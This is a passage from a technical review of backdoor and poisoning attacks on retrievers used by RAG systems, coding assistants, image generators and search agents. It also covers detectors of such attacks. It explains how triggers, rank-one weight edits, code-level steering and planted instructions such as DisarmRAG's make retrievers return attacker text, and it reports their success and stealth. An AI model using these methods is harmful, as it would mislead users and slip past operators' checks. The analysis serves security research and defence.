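| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
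| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 33.5% | 34.1% |

If the planted passages were ranked at random, one would reach the top five for about 0.24% of questions. The rates for questions without errors are not far above that, except on SQuAD, where the rate is somewhat higher. The rates for questions with errors vary widely between datasets, probably because of question length. Questions in TriviaQA and SQuAD tend to be longer, so a 10% error rate puts more errors into each.

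These results lack a control, because Long and colleagues don't report how the clean DPR handles questions with errors. An untampered model might also match bad grammar with bad grammar. A smaller test on Contriever, with only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, does include this comparison. For questions with errors, planted passages reached the top five 1.6% of the time with the clean model and 8.9% with the backdoored one. For the top 25, the figures were 8.9% and 35.5%. Planted passages appeared four to six times as often with the backdoor, but the clean model also retrieved some of them.

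The backdoor was also less stealthy in the Contriever test. On questions without errors, recall within the top 100 fell from 81.5% for the clean model to 76.9% for the backdoored one. Although Long and colleagues call the two models comparable, an operator who had both could see that gap, but most operators would have only the backdoored one.

### Is 0.048% small?

Long and colleagues stress that the planted passages make up only 0.048% of the corpus, but that is 10,000 passages of 100 words each, and getting a million words into somebody else's collection is a substantial job. Ben-Tov and Sharif needed only ten crafted passages to capture many of the queries about a topic. Their ten passages cover just that topic, though, whereas the 10,000 are meant to work for every question with a mistake in it.

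The percentage of planted passages is also a poor guide to the attack's success. In side experiments on WebQuestions, Long and colleagues used 210,000 passages and 100 planted ones, which kept the share at 0.048%. The top-five hit rate was 6.6%, compared with 12.5% in the full corpus, and the top-50 rate was 15.3%, compared with 35.3%. The smaller corpus should have helped the attacker, because it contains fewer genuine passages to compete with the planted ones.

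The most likely explanation is that errors and subject matter combine to raise a passage's rank. Among 10,000 random passages, a few will be close to the subject of any given question, and the bonus lifts those few above the genuine results. For example, when asked in faulty English which college John Nash went to, the backdoored retriever returned a planted passage about someone's high-school debating and NASA internship. An attacker advertising a single product would not have passages on so many subjects, so the smaller test better indicates what that attacker could achieve. The planted text does not need to resemble Wikipedia, though. With 100 film reviews as the planted passages, the top-25 hit rate was 14.5%, compared with 11.8% for Wikipedia text.

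The type of corpus probably matters too. Wikipedia is mostly grammatical, so few genuine passages received the bonus. In a collection of forum posts or customer messages, many would receive it, and the attacker's text would compete with more passages for a high ranking. Long and colleagues did not test such a corpus.

The training data may be the harder requirement to meet. Poisoning a fifth of the 58,900 training pairs in Natural Questions would mean altering about 11,800. Doing that unnoticed in an established dataset would be difficult, but an attacker who publishes a dataset controls all of it. When Long and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 5% to 50%, the attack's success generally rose, though not between 15% and 30%.

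### Why hard negatives helped the attacker

The attacker in this scenario doesn't choose how the victim trains, so Long and colleagues tried several mixtures of negative examples on WebQuestions. The table again counts results in the top five.

| Negatives for each question | Planted, no errors | Planted, with errors | Correct, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 0.1% | 3.5% | 51.1% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 0.3% | 10.3% | 60.9% |
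| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 0.3% | 12.5% | 59.7% |
| 63 in-batch with poisoned passages left out, 64 hard | 7.2% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| 128 hard | 14.5% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

When a fifth of the pairs are poisoned, about 25 of the 127 in-batch negatives also contain errors. These negatives get the same bonus as the right passage, so the bonus can't help the model tell them apart. The other negatives are error-free, but most are on unrelated subjects and easy to reject by meaning, so $P_{\text{clean}}$ soon becomes small and training does little to increase $b$.

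Hard negatives change this because they share the question's subject, which makes them difficult to reject by meaning. BM25 also picked them from text without inserted errors, so $P_{\text{clean}}$ stays large and the model can reduce the loss most easily by detecting the errors. When Long and colleagues left the poisoned passages out of the in-batch negatives, the hit rate rose from 10.3% to 50.1%, which is good evidence for this explanation.

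The same change made the backdoor easier to notice. With hard negatives alone, planted passages reached the top five for 14.5% of error-free questions, probably because no question in this setting has a faulty passage as a wrong candidate, so the model doesn't learn to keep faulty passages away from normal questions. The correct passage still appeared about as often as before, so an accuracy benchmark would not reveal the problem, but someone reading the results might notice the planted passages.

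Giving up hard negatives as a defence would make retrieval much less accurate, since top-five accuracy was 51.1% without them and 59.7% with the usual mixture. The experiment suggests that developers could defend the model with less loss of accuracy by making sure that passages with the suspicious pattern also appear as wrong candidates. However, they would have to know the pattern, and Long and colleagues didn't test this defence.

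### Which errors work, and what removes them

Some mistakes work much better as triggers than others. In tests that used one type of error at a time, planted passages reached the top five for about 20% of questions with wrong verb forms or odd synonyms, 13% with wrong articles, 9% with singular and plural confused, and only 2% with wrong prepositions.

The filters that catch crafted passages do poorly here because a planted passage is ordinary prose with a few errors. Its likelihood under GPT-2 and the length of its vector were both within the normal range. Paraphrasing the questions with ChatGPT worked far better, reducing the top-five hit rate in the smaller corpus from 6.6% to 0.1%, about the same as for questions without errors.

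Long and colleagues consider paraphrasing queries an impractical defense because developers would have to anticipate the attack and because a paraphrase may change the question. The first objection seems weak, since their instruction to ChatGPT asked only for a paraphrase and didn't mention grammar, so a developer could use it without knowing the trigger. But paraphrasing fails if the retriever also receives the original wording, as it does in the search agent that Xu and colleagues studied.

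It is uncertain how often the trigger would occur in practice. Long and colleagues found no figures for search engines, but cite estimates of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts. Many searches are strings of keywords without articles or prepositions. The experiments used full questions, so they don't show whether such searches would activate the backdoor.

### Topics and stock phrases

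Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, study prompt injection, in which planted text gives the language model instructions that its operator did not intend. According to Xu and colleagues, Clop and Teglia backdoor the retriever during training so that queries about a chosen topic return one fixed document containing such an instruction.

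This avoids the difficulty Dai and colleagues had in optimising an instruction to rank first and still read naturally. With a backdoored retriever, the instruction can stay in plain English because the model places it near the topic's queries. Those queries already lie close together, which should make the link easy to learn. Users don't have to type anything unusual, but everyone who asks about the topic gets the document, so the attack is easier to notice than one with a rare trigger. A general benchmark with few questions on that topic would still not reveal it.

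In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) put several backdoors into one retriever. Some respond to rare character strings that the attacker types, others to stock phrases that users might enter without knowing their effect. The team uses a language model to write passages that support the attacker's answer, then trains the retriever on pairs of these passages and questions containing a trigger. These pairs are false, unlike those in Long and colleagues' data, so a reviewer who checked them could notice.

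Cheng and colleagues give each kind of question its own target so that the backdoors don't interfere with each other. For example, all "who" questions that contain a trigger lead to the same name. They also extract subject-object relations from each query and use them as additional positive examples. The attacker then publishes the retriever and its collection of texts together as a ready-made knowledge source, and can therefore put passages in the corpus directly.

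On Natural Questions, four language models gave exactly the attacker's answer for 77–90% of triggered questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, Vicuna, LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM did so for 75–78% when the triggers were rare strings and 61–67% when they were stock phrases. Without the attack, three of the four models gave the attacker's answer to 1.5–5% of the Natural Questions items. The figure for ChatGLM was 57%, which is hard to explain unless it is a misprint. All four are early open models, and newer ones might be less likely to follow the planted passages.

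### Vulnerable code in search results

Some coding assistants retrieve existing programs and show them to a language model as examples. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) backdoored the retriever in such a system. Their attack, VenomRACG, makes the retriever return code with security flaws when a request contains a chosen common word, such as "file".

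The attacker does not need to change the search request. In the training data, the attacker finds every pair whose description contains a chosen word, such as "file", and renames one variable or function in the matching code to an unusual marker. Li, Lin and colleagues placed the marker where it changed the code's vector most, so the model could not match the code to its description by meaning and had to learn the marker. Placing it where it changed the vector least lowered the top-ten hit rate for "file" from 63.7% to 28.2%.

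They trained CodeBERT, a 2020 model for text and code, on about 412,000 pairs and planted ten flawed snippets in a collection of 22,176. The planted snippets made up 0.045% of the collection, almost the same share as in Long and colleagues' experiment, which used about a thousand times as many items. For requests containing one of three common words, the planted code reached the top five results in 37–51% of cases. A single planted snippet reached the top ten for 18.8% of requests containing "file", and planting 100 snippets raised that to 92.3%.

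Hard negatives can't explain this success, because training used only in-batch negatives. But the marker was rarer than the grammatical errors. Each of the three words occurs in 6–8% of requests, so a batch of 64 would contain only about four or five other snippets with the marker. The cancelling effect that weakened the link in Long and colleagues' in-batch experiment would therefore be much smaller here.

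VenomRACG's effect on the generated code is less certain than its headline result suggests. Under this attack, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code in up to 41% of the targeted cases, compared with 18% without an attack. In the same tests, an older attack, BadCode, got its snippets into the top ten for at most 4% of requests, yet GPT-4o still wrote vulnerable code in 21–26% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 7.6% without an attack to 18–23% under BadCode. Planted code that was hardly ever retrieved can't have caused these increases, so the figures without an attack aren't a fair baseline. Compared with BadCode, VenomRACG raised the rate by 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the word, the language model and the attacker's knowledge of the collection.

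DeepSeek-R1 also judged which programs were vulnerable. In a check on 100 programs, it flagged 71% of those that human reviewers considered vulnerable and 23% of those they considered safe. False alarms could therefore account for most of the vulnerability rate under BadCode.

Retrieval quality on other requests looked better after the attack, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.614 for the clean model and 0.657–0.669 for the backdoored ones. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that their method sharpened the boundary between targeted and other requests. But five of the six models they backdoored with older methods also scored higher than the clean one, which suggests that the clean model differed from the rest in its training or test queries.

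### The four text and code attacks compared

TrojanRAG's success figure counts answers, while those for Long and colleagues and VenomRACG count retrieved passages, so the column is not a ranking.

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned training pairs | Planted passages | Success with trigger | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical errors | 20% | 10,000 of 21 million | Top five for 9–52% of questions | Top-five accuracy within 1.2 points of the clean model |
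| Clop and Teglia | Topic of the query | – | One fixed document | – | – |
| TrojanRAG | Rare strings or stock phrases | – | Texts written to support the attacker's answers | Attacker's answer for 77–90% of Natural Questions | Reported as maintained |
| VenomRACG | One common word | All pairs with the word, which occurs in 6–8% of requests | 10 of about 22,000 | Top five for 37–51% of requests | Mean reciprocal rank 0.66–0.67, clean model 0.61 |

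### Image generators that retrieve examples

Diffusion models generate a picture by gradually removing noise. Some first retrieve images related to the prompt and use them as a guide, which allows the generator to be smaller. *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same kind of backdoor works on these models. The attack, BadRDM, adds a small number of images to the database and uses a malicious form of contrastive training to link text triggers to them. When a prompt contains a trigger, the retriever returns the attacker's images, which then guide the generated picture.

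Fang and colleagues report that their attack worked well on two tasks and did little damage to normal output. It succeeded 90.9% of the time when the generator worked from a class label and 96.4% when it worked from a text prompt, according to a third-party summary, Papernotes' *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*.

The generated image depends on the prompt as well as the retrieved images. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* criticises earlier attacks because their retrieved images conflict with what the user asked for. It proposes planting images of a target class and learning a suitable trigger without access to the model's internals. A similar conflict occurs in text systems, where a language model may rely on its own knowledge over a planted passage.

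### What the attacks depend on

The four text and code attacks and BadRDM each require both a poisoned retriever and planted items in the collection it searches. In TrojanRAG, a single download supplies both. Long and colleagues' attacker has to tamper with the training data and the corpus separately. Anyone who controls the corpus could try crafted passages instead, but the backdoor's passages have the advantage of reading normally and working for questions on any subject. Other retriever backdoors can work without planted passages. Xu and colleagues degraded an agent's answers by poisoning 9.1% of the training examples, leaving the corpus unchanged.

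The attacker may not need to know what is in the target collection. Li, Lin and colleagues chose which flawed snippets to plant by analysing either the target collection or public code as a substitute. With public code, the top-ten hit rate was higher for two of the three words and lower for "file" (55.8%, against 63.7% with the target collection).

The choice of retriever is a more serious limit. DPR and CodeBERT both date from 2020 and are small by current standards. The success with Contriever shows that poisoned data can affect a model with different initial training, but Contriever is similar in size and age. Neither Long and colleagues nor Li, Lin and colleagues tested an embedding model built on a large language model. A larger model might learn the shortcut faster, or it might match texts by meaning so well that it gains less from the shortcut.

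They also didn't test what happens if the victim trains the backdoored retriever further on clean data. The simple score from earlier suggests that this may not reliably help. If the new queries contain no trigger, $t(q)$ is zero, so the loss doesn't depend on $b$ and training doesn't directly lower it. Even with triggered queries, training pushes $b$ down only when passages with the attacker's pattern appear among the wrong candidates, which is unlikely in clean data. A real network could still lose the link as its shared weights change. Cheng and colleagues chose rare strings partly because they hoped clean training wouldn't affect them. By the same reasoning, a common trigger such as bad grammar should be easier to unlearn, because ordinary data contain it in both queries and passages.

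## Experiments with directly altered models

Poisoned training data affect a retriever only through a training run that someone else controls. An attacker who supplies the finished model can change its weights or code directly, then test and adjust the change before publishing the model. The main difficulty is changing the results for chosen queries without lowering quality on the others, because ordinary retrieval tests would reveal a general decline.

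### Why a small edit can stay local

Each layer of the network multiplies an internal state $h$, the list of numbers that represents the text at that point, by a weight matrix $W$. The simplest edit adds a matrix built from two vectors, $u$ and $v$. Such a matrix is called rank-one because all its rows are multiples of a single vector. After the edit, the layer computes

$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u$$

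The output moves along $u$ by an amount that depends on how far $h$ extends along $v$. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $u$ is (2, −1), the added matrix has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), so every weight changes.

| Internal state $h$ | Component along $v$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (2.0, −1.0) |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.6 | (1.2, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.0 | (0.0, 0.0) |

An attacker would match $v$ to the internal state of the target query and choose $u$ so that the final vector moves towards the planted passage. This change can be much more selective in a real layer than in two dimensions. If a layer has 3,072 inputs and the states are spread evenly over all directions, an unrelated state typically has a component along $v$ of only about 2% of its length.

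However, internal states may be as unevenly spread as finished embeddings. Suppose all states have length one and share a common part that makes up 20% of their squared length. If $v$ is the target query's own state, an unrelated query receives 20% of the intended shift. The attacker can avoid this by aligning $v$ with only the individual part of the target's state. Unrelated queries then don't move, and the target still gets its full shift if $u$ is made about 12% longer. The attacker therefore needs to know something about the other queries to keep an edit local.

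In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss for one example with respect to one weight matrix is also an outer product of two vectors, provided a single state passes through the layer. But fine-tuning applies many such changes in every layer, and each layer also receives altered input from the layers before it. If the loss measures only how well one query matches one planted text, training may also move the embeddings of many other texts towards the same place.

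Dai and colleagues trained Contriever directly to raise the similarity between a target query and a planted text, and its recall within the top 100 on Natural Questions fell from 77.3% to about 4%. Their own low-rank edit, which adds together a few rank-one changes, lowered recall by 1.1 percentage points. Protecting the other queries also required a term in the loss that holds query vectors in place. Without it, the low-rank edit lowered recall by 67 points.

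Fine-tuning all the weights can also leave ordinary results largely intact if the training data include enough clean examples. Xu and colleagues used about ten clean examples for each poisoned one when they trained retrievers to promote a chosen document. On clean questions, the F1 score of the final answers fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

### Moving an instruction towards a chosen question

DisarmRAG, an attack designed by Dai and colleagues, plants false passages and an instruction that weakens the language model's checking. It also alters the retriever to return this instruction for the target question.

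A second neural network, called a hypernetwork, computes the edit by converting the gradient for the desired change into a low-rank update to the retriever's weights. Dai and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 100 examples to bring the instruction's vector close to the target query's, while keeping other queries away from the instruction and harmless instructions away from the target query.

The loss also penalises movement of the query vectors, so the edit mainly moves the instruction's vector. In the toy example from the start, this is like turning passage B towards a fixed query. Moving the query would disturb the ranking of genuine passages for it and for similar queries, but no user depends on where the attacker's text lies. Paraphrasing the question stopped the attacks with emoticons and grammatical errors, but it doesn't stop this one, because the paraphrase's vector is close to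 the original question's and the instruction's vector is now nearby.

The altered retriever returned the instruction in its top five results for 96–100% of the target questions, across two versions of Contriever and three question sets. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, the system gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time, compared with 48% under the strongest competing attack, the version of *PoisonedRAG* that uses the retriever's weights. The success rate ranged from 65% to 95% across all the retrievers, question sets and six language models in the main test. An answer counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one.

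The system prompt in these tests told the language model to check the context. The attack's success rate stayed between 85% and 94% when other prompts told the model to ignore instructions in the retrieved text.

#### How much the altered model adds

Most of DisarmRAG's advantage over *PoisonedRAG* comes from getting the instruction into the language model's context. Dai and colleagues also tested a version that left the retriever unaltered and used GASLITE to make the instruction rank highly. It succeeded 83% of the time, so altering the retriever added 11 percentage points. A perplexity filter cut the GASLITE version's success rate to 35% but had no effect on DisarmRAG, whose instruction can stay in plain English.

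DisarmRAG also worked when the retriever scored passages by cosine similarity instead of inner product. Limiting vector length, which stopped crafted passages on Contriever, would therefore not be enough to stop this attack.

#### The cost of more targets

The 94% figure comes from 100 separately altered copies of the retriever, each aimed at a single question. An attacker who publishes one file would probably want it to cover several questions. The table gives the range across three question sets, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o mini writing the answers. The losses are percentage-point drops on ordinary queries.

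| Target questions in one model | Attacker's answer given | Loss in recall, top 100 | Loss in mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84–94% | 0.1–1.1 | 0.1–0.3 |
| 5 | 83–90% | 0.9–1.4 | 0.1–1.2 |
| 10 | 81–84% | 1.4–1.8 | 0.4–3.6 |
| 20 | 79–83% | 2.8–3.4 | 1.4–4.4 |
| 25 | 78–83% | 3.3–3.6 | 1.7–5.2 |

According to the paper, most ranking losses with 25 targets were below two points, but on HotpotQA all three ranking measures fell by 4.1 to 5.2 points. Even a single target can cause a larger loss on other data, such as the fact-checking set FEVER, where the mean reciprocal rank fell from 66.0% to 64.0%.

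Results also depend on the retriever. Editing GTE, a newer embedding model, for one question lowered its recall on Natural Questions by 3.5 points, about as much as editing Contriever for 25 targets did. The attack also succeeded less often on GTE, at 65–73% depending on the language model.

An operator could detect losses of this size by comparing the file's scores with the original model's. But many public retrievers are adapted from another model for a particular language or field, and their scores differ from the original's anyway. An unrelated instruction in the results for ordinary questions would be a clearer sign of tampering, but Dai and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

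### One edit for a hundred questions

CAREAttack, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, calculates most of its edit from a formula. Let $k$ be the target query's state as it enters a layer and $r$ the desired change in that layer's output. For one query, the edit is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top}{k\cdot k+\lambda}$$

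This is a rank-one change with $u$ equal to $r$ and $v$ proportional to $k$. The constant $\lambda$ limits the size of the edit. The direction $r$ points away from the genuine passages that compete for the query and towards the attacker's passages. Unlike DisarmRAG, CAREAttack therefore mainly moves the query's vector.

Edits for several queries can interfere with one another. If two queries have states with a cosine similarity of 0.9 but need opposite changes of equal size, adding their edits leaves each with a tenth of its intended shift. CAREAttack puts such queries in separate groups, calculates an edit for each group, and removes the parts of the edits that oppose each other before adding them.

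The formula uses only the target queries' states, so it doesn't preserve the rankings for other queries. In a second stage, Liu and colleagues record how the original retriever ranks passages for a sample of other queries. They then adjust the edited weights to restore those rankings while keeping the attacker's passages ahead for the target queries.

Tests of the attack used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is built on a large language model, and BGE-M3. Each test had 100 target questions, with five planted passages for each question. The table gives the average number of those five passages that appeared in the top five results.

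| Question set | Retriever | Original retriever | After CAREAttack | Original retriever, *PoisonedRAG* text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Qwen3 | 2.65 | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Natural Questions | BGE-M3 | 3.18 | 4.90 | 4.84 |
| MS MARCO | Qwen3 | 1.87 | 4.84 | 4.29 |
| MS MARCO | BGE-M3 | 2.41 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| HotpotQA | BGE-M3 | 4.87 | 4.99 | 5.00 |

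The "Original retriever" column gives figures with the planted passages already in the corpus. On HotpotQA, the unaltered retriever ranked nearly all of them in the top five, which left little room for improvement. On the other two sets, CAREAttack moved far more of them into the results. The weight-based version of *PoisonedRAG* achieved most of the same gain, but its passages began with conspicuous strings of unrelated tokens. As with DisarmRAG, the benefit of altering the model is largely that the planted text reads normally.

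The extra retrieved passages changed answers most on MS MARCO. With the Qwen3 retriever, the attack raised the share of answers containing the false claim from 29% to 78% for LLaMA-7B and from 47% to 93% for Mistral-7B. On HotpotQA, the share rose only from 76% to 81% for LLaMA-7B and from 94% to 96% for Mistral-7B. Both language models date from 2023. The system also asked for a concise response, which made models easier to mislead in tests by Dai and colleagues.

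#### What happens to other queries

To measure side effects, Liu and colleagues counted the correct passages in the top five for queries they had not targeted. CAREAttack changed the average count by 0.002 to 0.021. On Natural Questions with Qwen3, the second-stage repair reduced the change from 0.075 to 0.002.

These changes are larger relative to the low starting counts than the absolute numbers suggest. On MS MARCO, the original Qwen3 retriever found an average of 0.35 correct passages per target question. If the average is similar for the other queries, a change of 0.021 is about 6%. The measure can also hide changes, because a correct passage lost on one query cancels one gained on another. Comparing the results query by query would show these changes.

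The comparison with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains low-rank additions to the weights, is more evidence that low rank does not keep an edit local. LoRA changed the average count by 0.15 on MS MARCO with Qwen3 and by 0.44 on Natural Questions with BGE-M3. LoRA affected 14.8% of the weights in Qwen3, while CAREAttack changed 1.6%, all in three late layers. CAREAttack worked less well on early layers, possibly because all the later layers process the change before it reaches the final vector.

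Liu and colleagues found that most of the attack's effect survived further fine-tuning on clean data. They did not test reworded versions of the target questions. The edit depends on the query's internal state, so a paraphrase with a different state would receive only part of the shift.

### Search agents over an unchanged corpus

DisarmRAG and CAREAttack used planted passages in their tests. Xu and colleagues instead gave a search agent a backdoored retriever and left its Wikipedia corpus unchanged. They trained the retriever on clean and poisoned examples. The backdoor responds to a trigger in the user's question, which reaches the retriever in every round.

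The attack has three versions with different aims:

- **Withholding evidence.** The training teaches the retriever to treat passages with very low relevance as the right results for triggered questions. The agent then lacks the facts it needs, and its next query builds on irrelevant text.
- **Repeating one document.** The retriever learns to return a chosen document from the existing corpus, whatever the agent asks next.
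- **Prolonging the search.** A separate model learns from recorded searches which passages tend to come just before the agent stops. The retriever then learns to favour passages that score low on this measure.

#### Withheld evidence

When the trigger was present, the version that withholds evidence lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points compared with clean questions on the same altered retriever. On clean questions, F1 stayed within two points of the original retriever's. The losses were larger on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents, than on TriviaQA, where the language model can probably answer more of the questions from memory.

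For their main test, Xu and colleagues don't report how the original retriever handles questions with the trigger inserted, and an added word could worsen an untampered system's results too. A smaller test avoids this problem by using 90 unmodified questions that already contain one of the triggers, a common English word. On these, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the altered retriever than with the original. This result also shows that a user can activate the backdoor by accident.

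#### The same document in every round

For the second version, Xu and colleagues chose the corpus entry on Pavia Cathedral, which is irrelevant to most of the test questions. With the trigger present, this entry was among the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of questions, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points.

The document also appeared for 1.8–2.7% of clean questions, whereas the original retriever had never returned it. An operator who counts how often each document appears could notice one unrelated page turning up for about one question in 45. The agent may have caused some of these appearances, because it writes its own queries and might use the trigger word in them.

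The experiment shows that the attacker can keep a document in the agent's search results, but not that the document would persuade the agent of anything. Promoting a page about a cathedral mainly displaces useful evidence. A real attacker would promote a document that supports a particular claim, to get the agent to repeat that claim.

#### Longer searches

Xu and colleagues trained the third version at three intensities. The table shows the change between clean and triggered questions on the same altered retriever, as a range across HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

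| Intensity | Search rounds | Tokens in the final context | Response time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +16% to +25% | +14% to +20% | +6% to +27% | −9 to −13 points |
| Medium | +50% to +72% | +35% to +56% | +47% to +64% | −20 to −27 points |
| High | +78% to +88% | +81% to +87% | +80% to +126% | −24 to −29 points |

An operator who pays for computing time pays nearly twice as much for each triggered question at high intensity and gets a worse answer. The special training for long searches may not explain all of the extra cost, since an agent that keeps receiving useless passages will often search again. The cathedral attack lengthened searches by 35% to 59%, although Xu and colleagues had not trained it to do so.

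### Backdoors in the model's code

An attacker can also leave the learned weights alone and add a few operations to the code that runs the model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this for models that process both images and text. Their code checks the input for a trigger and, if it finds one, adds a fixed vector to the internal state at a chosen layer:

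$$\tilde{h} = h + T(x)\,s$$

Here $T(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the steering vector. To calculate $s$, the attacker runs two small sets of prompts through the model, one with the desired concept and one without it. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal states on the two sets, multiplied by a chosen strength. For models that answer questions about images, Briglia and colleagues pair every prompt with the same neutral picture, so that the difference reflects the wording and not whether an image is present.

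Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the output is identical to the original model's. A clean benchmark therefore can't detect the backdoor, whereas the edits to weights always change other results slightly. The trigger can be a word tied to a topic, or a character that looks like an ordinary letter but is encoded differently. However, an operator who loads the weights into a trusted copy of the original code would not run the added operations.

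Briglia and colleagues report that the method could bias the ranking of search results, as well as generated images and answers about pictures. In retrieval, the geometry creates a trade-off in how strongly to steer. Suppose the finished query vector has length one and the code adds a vector $s$ at right angles to it.

| Length of $s$ | Cosine with the attacker's direction | Cosine with the original query |
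|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Passages that answer the question can still outrank the attacker's if the steering vector is short. A long vector makes all triggered query embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so the queries return much the same results whatever the user asked, and those results would look obviously wrong to a reader.

The layer where the code adds $s$ affects this trade-off. In the last layer, the shift is the same for every triggered query. If the code adds $s$ earlier, the remaining layers process it together with the rest of the text, so the final shift can depend on the question. This may preserve more of the question's meaning, but the later layers may also weaken the shift or send it in an unwanted direction. The attacker therefore has to test different layers and strengths on the model being altered.

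If the same code processes queries and passages, a trigger in both has a further effect. With inner-product scoring and $s$ at right angles to both vectors, their score becomes

$$(q+s)\cdot(p+s) = q\cdot p + \|s\|^2$$

Long and colleagues' retriever learned the same kind of bonus for texts with grammatical errors. Here, the attacker sets the size of the bonus directly and needs no poisoned training data.

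### Access, targets and planted text

The four studies require different kinds of access and affect different queries.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Queries affected | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisarmRAG (Dai and colleagues) | Weights, with a low-rank edit | 1 to 25 chosen questions | A planted instruction and false passages for each question |
| CAREAttack (Liu and colleagues) | Weights in three late layers | 100 chosen questions per test | Five target passages per question, planted in the tests |
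| Backdoor in the Loop (Xu and colleagues) | Weights, by training on clean and poisoned examples | Any question with the trigger | Nothing added; one version promotes an existing document |
| Steering in code (Briglia and colleagues) | Model code and a stored vector | Any input with the trigger | Nothing added for the steering itself |

DisarmRAG and CAREAttack need no trigger, so they affect everyone who asks a targeted question. A general benchmark is unlikely to include those questions. However, the attacker has to choose the questions before publishing the model and needs a way to get text into the victim's corpus. An operator who controls every document in the corpus would block DisarmRAG, because there would be no instruction for the altered retriever to return.

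Controlling the corpus doesn't block the attack by Xu and colleagues, which can withhold evidence or waste computing time using only existing documents. An attacker could spread a specific falsehood only if a document in the corpus already contained it.

CAREAttack could also promote existing documents, and Liu and colleagues' description of the attacker includes this possibility. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested whether promoting a document already in a clean corpus makes a language model adopt the claim that the document supports.

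## Tests of detecting and removing a compromised model

Most of the attacks on retrievers described so far leave ordinary search quality nearly intact, so an operator who downloads a model can't tell from a benchmark alone whether it has been compromised. Researchers have therefore adapted backdoor detectors from image and text classification. Their results are easy to misread because the tests measure four different things.

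| Question | What the tester needs | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this query triggered? | Vectors or search results for a batch of queries | Whether the query is merely unusual |
| Is this model altered? | The model's files, and usually a trusted model to compare them with | Whether the change is malicious |
| Does the system behave oddly? | Records of results, answers and costs | Which component is at fault |
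| Has a repair removed the backdoor? | Queries that contain the trigger | Whether the model has another backdoor |

Most of the detectors that researchers have tried on retrievers classify queries rather than models, but someone deciding whether to deploy a downloaded model needs to know whether the model itself is compromised.

### How query-level detectors work

Activation clustering looks for a separate group among the vectors of many queries. Xu and colleagues reduce each query vector to at most 50 main directions, split the vectors into two clusters with k-means and treat the smaller cluster as suspicious. This works if the trigger moves the affected queries to a region of their own. If the two clusters instead reflect two subjects, the method wrongly flags the queries about one of them.

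Spectral signatures find the one direction along which the query vectors vary most. A query gets a high score if it lies far from the average in that direction. If a share $p$ of the queries contains a trigger that shifts their vectors by a distance $\delta$, the shift adds

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. With half the queries triggered, this is $0.25\,\delta^2$. At 3% it is $0.029\,\delta^2$, and at one in a million it is practically zero. The method therefore needs a batch with a fair number of triggered queries, or a trigger that moves vectors a very long way.

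Both methods began as ways to clean training data, when the defender has the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues use them this way in their work on VenomRACG and report that their poisoned code evades both, while a specialised detector, KillBadCode, found every poisoned sample from the older BadCode attack. The buyer of a finished model usually has no training data to examine.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. Xu and colleagues place one adjustable vector $u$ before the tokens of ordinary questions and optimise it to maximise

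$$D_{\text{suspect}}(u) - 0.5\,D_{\text{clean}}(u)$$

where $D$ is the average cosine distance that $u$ moves a model's query vectors. The second term discourages inputs that would disturb any model. The detector then flags queries that contain a token similar to $u$. This method needs a clean reference model as well as access to the suspect model's gradients.

Perturbation tests change a query and measure the effect. A query containing a trigger may give unusually stable results, because the trigger determines them whatever the other words are. One version of the test inserts eight ordinary words, one at a time, and compares the top three results before and after. Another, based on the RAP method, measures how far the query's vector moves. A third, based on STRIP, joins the first half of the question to the second halves of other questions and measures how varied the results are.

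### Seven detectors on a backdoored retriever

Xu and colleagues tested seven such detectors on 1,000 unmodified questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Thirty of the questions contained the trigger, a common English word. In each of 200 runs, the researchers used 128 unlabelled questions to fit the detectors that need fitting and calculated AUROC on the other 872. The table gives the average distance of AUROC from 50%, so the maximum is 50 points.

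| Detector | Backdoor that withholds evidence | Backdoor that repeats one document |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 |
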